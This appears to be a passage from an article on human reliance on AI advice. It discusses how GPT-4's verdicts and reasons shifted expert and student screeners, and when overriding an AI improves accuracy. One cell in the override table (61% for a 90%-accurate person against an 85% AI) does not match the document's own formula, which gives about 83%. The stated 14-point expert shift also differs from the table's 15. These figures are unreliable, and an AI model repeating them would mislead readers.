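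The researchers report that the AI's effects were consistent across experts and non-experts, and their overall test seems to support this. GPT-4's verdicts alone lowered the pass rate by 5 points among experts and 8 among the students, while verdicts with reasons lowered it by 12 and 11. But the pass rate is a poor measure of influence here, because a screener who follows GPT-4 more closely will pass more of the entries it passes and fewer of the ones it fails, and these changes partly cancel out.

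Reporting the results separately for each type of verdict avoids this problem. The table shows how many percentage points screeners moved towards GPT-4's verdict, compared with screeners of the same kind who didn't see it.

| GPT-4's verdict | Experts, verdict only | Students, verdict only | Experts, with reasons | Students, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 7 | 14 | 3 | 16 |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 19 | 23 | 16 | 25 |
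| Fail on a matter of opinion | 12 | 23 | 27 | 34 |

The students moved further toward GPT-4's verdicts than the experts did in all six comparisons, but only the difference for passes with reasons is significant on its own. Averaged over all the decisions, the gap was about 7 points when participants saw only verdicts and about 10 points when they also saw reasons. Those averages are less certain than they look because each person made many decisions. The students also had more room to move on the entries that GPT-4 passed, because without its help they agreed with it less often than the experts did.

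The experts were probably more independent of GPT-4, and they took about 13 seconds longer over each entry. But its reasons still influenced them on matters of opinion. On those rejections, adding reasons moved the experts a further 14 points towards GPT-4 and the students a further 11. Lane and colleagues likewise report in a shorter conference version that the reasons influenced subjective judgments at every level of expertise.

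We don't know whether the experts were right to hold back. Lane and colleagues did not test whether AI help improved experts' choices more than students'. Such a test might favour the experts because the quality ratings came from MIT Solve judges, who may share the experts' idea of a good entry.

### When it pays to override the AI

When a person and an AI disagree about a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Overriding the AI therefore improves decisions if the person is right in more than half of the disagreements. If a person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and their mistakes are unrelated, then:

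share of overrides that are right = h(1 − a) ÷ [h(1 − a) + a(1 − h)]

For example, an experienced recruiter who is right 73 per cent of the time will disagree with an AI that is right 85 per cent of the time in about 34 cases out of 100. She will be right and the AI wrong in 11 per cent of all cases (0.73 × 0.15), and the AI will be right and she wrong in 23 per cent (0.85 × 0.27), so about a third of her overrides will be right. The second row below is for an imaginary specialist who is right 90 per cent of the time.

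| Accuracy without AI | Right when overriding a 75% AI | Right when overriding an 85% AI | Right when overriding a 99% AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 47% | 32% | 3% |
| 90% | 75% | 61% | 8% |

A recruiter who overrides the AI every time she disagrees with it will do better than the AI only if she is more accurate. Her loss from overriding it grows with the AI's accuracy, from small with the weakest AI to large with the strongest. This could explain why Dell'Acqua's experienced recruiters gained less from near-perfect advice, even if they were only slightly more willing to reject it.

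A person who is less accurate than the AI overall can still improve on its results if she can tell which disagreements she is likely to be right about. Suppose 10 of the recruiter's 34 disagreements concern a local college whose courses she knows well, and she is right about 8 of them. If she overrides the AI only in those 10 cases, she corrects 8 mistakes and introduces 2, which raises the final accuracy from 85 to 91 per cent. To do this, she needs both knowledge the AI lacks and good metacognition. Years of experience may give her both, but they can also make her more confident without giving her either.

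Part of what looks like expertise may be a habit of relying on advice or ignoring it. Swaroop and colleagues' participants were all new to treating aliens, yet people who overrelied on the AI in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second. For hard puzzles under time pressure, showing the advice only after a first answer was associated with higher scores among people who overrelied more (70 per cent against 55), but made little difference to the others' scores. This was an exploratory analysis of a small part of the sample. If the result holds up, an employer could use a few practice decisions with known answers to find out which selectors benefit from committing to a judgment first. Those practice decisions might be a better guide than the selectors' job titles.
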